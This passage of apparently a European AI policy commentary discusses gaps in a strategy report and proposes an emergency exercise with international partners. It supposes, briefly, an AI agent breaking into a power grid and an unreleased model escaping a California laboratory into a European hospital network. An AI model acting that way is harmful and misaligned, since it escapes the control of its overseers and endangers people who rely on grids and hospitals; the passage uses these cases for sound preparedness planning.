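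*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is not a consensus document, and it leaves out military AI, the distribution of gains and the health of democracy, though it describes these questions as urgent too. They overlap with the areas where the AI Act protects people least, so the omission matters for the law. A crisis plan also works best for sudden events. A ministry could use one to find out whom to call when an AI agent breaks into a power grid, but the plan would be little help if the ministry's staff had gradually lost the ability to write its budget.

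The Commission has adopted parts of this approach. In her September speech, von der Leyen promised joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on evaluating advanced models and on early warning. An early warning is useful only if someone is ready to act on it, so the partners could test the arrangement by simulating, for example, an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory in California and reaches a European hospital network. They could record how long it took to identify the developer, find an authority with the power to act and isolate the affected computers. The exercise would cost little and could show which legal powers were missing before a real emergency.
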